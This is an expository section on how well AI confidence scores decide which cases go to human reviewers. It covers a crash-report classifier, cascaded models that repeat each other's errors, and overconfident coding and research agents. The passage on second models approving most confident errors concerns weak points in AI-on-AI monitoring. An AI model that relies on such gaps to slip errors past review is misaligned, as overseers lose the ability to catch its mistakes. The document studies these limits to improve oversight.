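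Missed cases can also go unnoticed when the review budget is low. Jev needed no review to reach 90% precision on vehicle defects, but it failed to flag almost half of the reports that mentioned one. The agency would have to read some unflagged reports too to find these.

The share of reports that people must review also depends on the answer key. The calculation leaves out 49 judgements on which the labellers disagreed or were unsure. Counting all of them as errors by Jev raises the overall share from 0.8% to 6.9%. When the researchers instead used the boxes ticked on the official crash form as the key, people would have had to read essentially every flagged report for eight of the nine factors that the form covers. An agency using that key would review about 62,000 reports a year, 11% of the total. Many of Jev's apparent errors were omissions on the form, where the officer had described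 a fact but not ticked its box.

A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many cases people will have to review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The system using GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time, and the one using Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To qualify for the same target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 system needed clinicians to review 39.2% of the audits and the Sonnet 5 system 29.6%, so the slightly more accurate system would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits.

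### Errors that two stages share

Many systems send uncertain cases to a stronger model because this is cheaper than asking a person. Tang and Zheng audited 28 early papers on typed decision models and found only two systems that sent low-confidence cases to people. One was the crash study, and the other did not evaluate the human step.

A second model can correct the first only where it makes different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Jev and three inexpensive language models 5,003 judgements to make about answers, essays and dialogues, and compared the results with human ratings. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, an estimated 50.3% would have matched, based on how often the models gave the same wrong answers in comparable cases. More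 expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

Passing Jev's less confident cases to one of the inexpensive models therefore added little. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. A different typed decision model, Perplexity's Decider, shared fewer errors with the language models, but the language models still repeated 86.5% of the errors Decider was most confident in.

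A single human reviewer may not correct all of Jev's confident errors. Of the 72 confident errors on cases with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters had disagreed. A reviewer might well side with Jev on some of these, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable opinions. The study did not test human reviewers as a fallback, so it doesn't show whether they would repeat Jev's errors.

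A system that defers only uncertain cases never sends its confident errors to reviewers, so even better reviewers can't catch them. People can find some of these errors by grading a sample of the released answers. A second language model would be a poor substitute for human graders, since it would probably approve most of the errors.

The same problem can arise when a question passes through two models before reaching a person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system for multiple-choice questions in which a small model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the question to a larger one. A person gets the question only if too much uncertainty remains. If the larger model confidently repeats the small model's mistake, the question never reaches the person.

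### Agents

An agent takes a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running commands. The operator needs to know whether the whole series will succeed, and the probability of any one step or sentence reveals little about that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents fix problems in real software. After one agent wrote a fix, a second agent using the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could look through the code but not run it.

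| Model | Actual success | Average prediction | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The predictions in the third column come from agents that had read the finished fix. All three models were highly overconfident, and their predictions were little better than chance at separating successes from failures. Predictions made before the work started, from the task description and the existing code, were slightly better at this. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking fix makes the agent more confident and less attentive to the difficulty of the task.

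Asking the second agent to look for bugs before making its prediction reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one case, an agent doing a normal review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new data, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for normal reviews.

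For GPT-5.2-Codex, searching for bugs lowered predictions by almost the same amount on good and bad fixes. An operator could have lowered them more easily by rescaling, which reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But rescaling does not change the ranking, so it would not help the operator decide which fixes to send to a programmer. For the other two models, the bug search lowered predictions more on bad fixes than on good ones, which is what an operator needs, but neither result was statistically significant.

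Agreement between models was no more reliable. In 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work started on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After the search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

A warning partway through a task would save time and money, but confidence is least useful at that stage. Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its tasks to 17% at three quarters, and it fell by similar amounts whether the fix later succeeded or failed.

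*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines when confidence becomes informative in online research. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no confidence score tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85. Early on, combining several scores predicted no better than stated confidence alone.

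Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes of direction. Confidence early in an attempt often refers to an approach that the agent will soon abandon. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. In one attempt, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over three unsuccessful searches, then to 55% for the fourth, which combined the clues and led to the right man. The agent finished at 95%. After the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps.

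The study of research agents recommends letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in its experiments than stepping in earlier. An operator could instead send low-confidence cases to a person, but it is unclear whether this would work for programming, where even the predictions made at the end were poor. The two studies used different models, and a research agent can check a short answer against the pages it finds, whereas the reviewing agents in the software study could not run the code.

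Waiting until the end is also safe only if the agent's actions can be undone. The research agents only searched and read web pages, so an abandoned attempt did no harm. An agent that sends emails or deletes files may do damage before its confidence becomes informative. It would need to ask before each action that can't be undone, as the robots in KnowNo did when more than one action seemed plausible.
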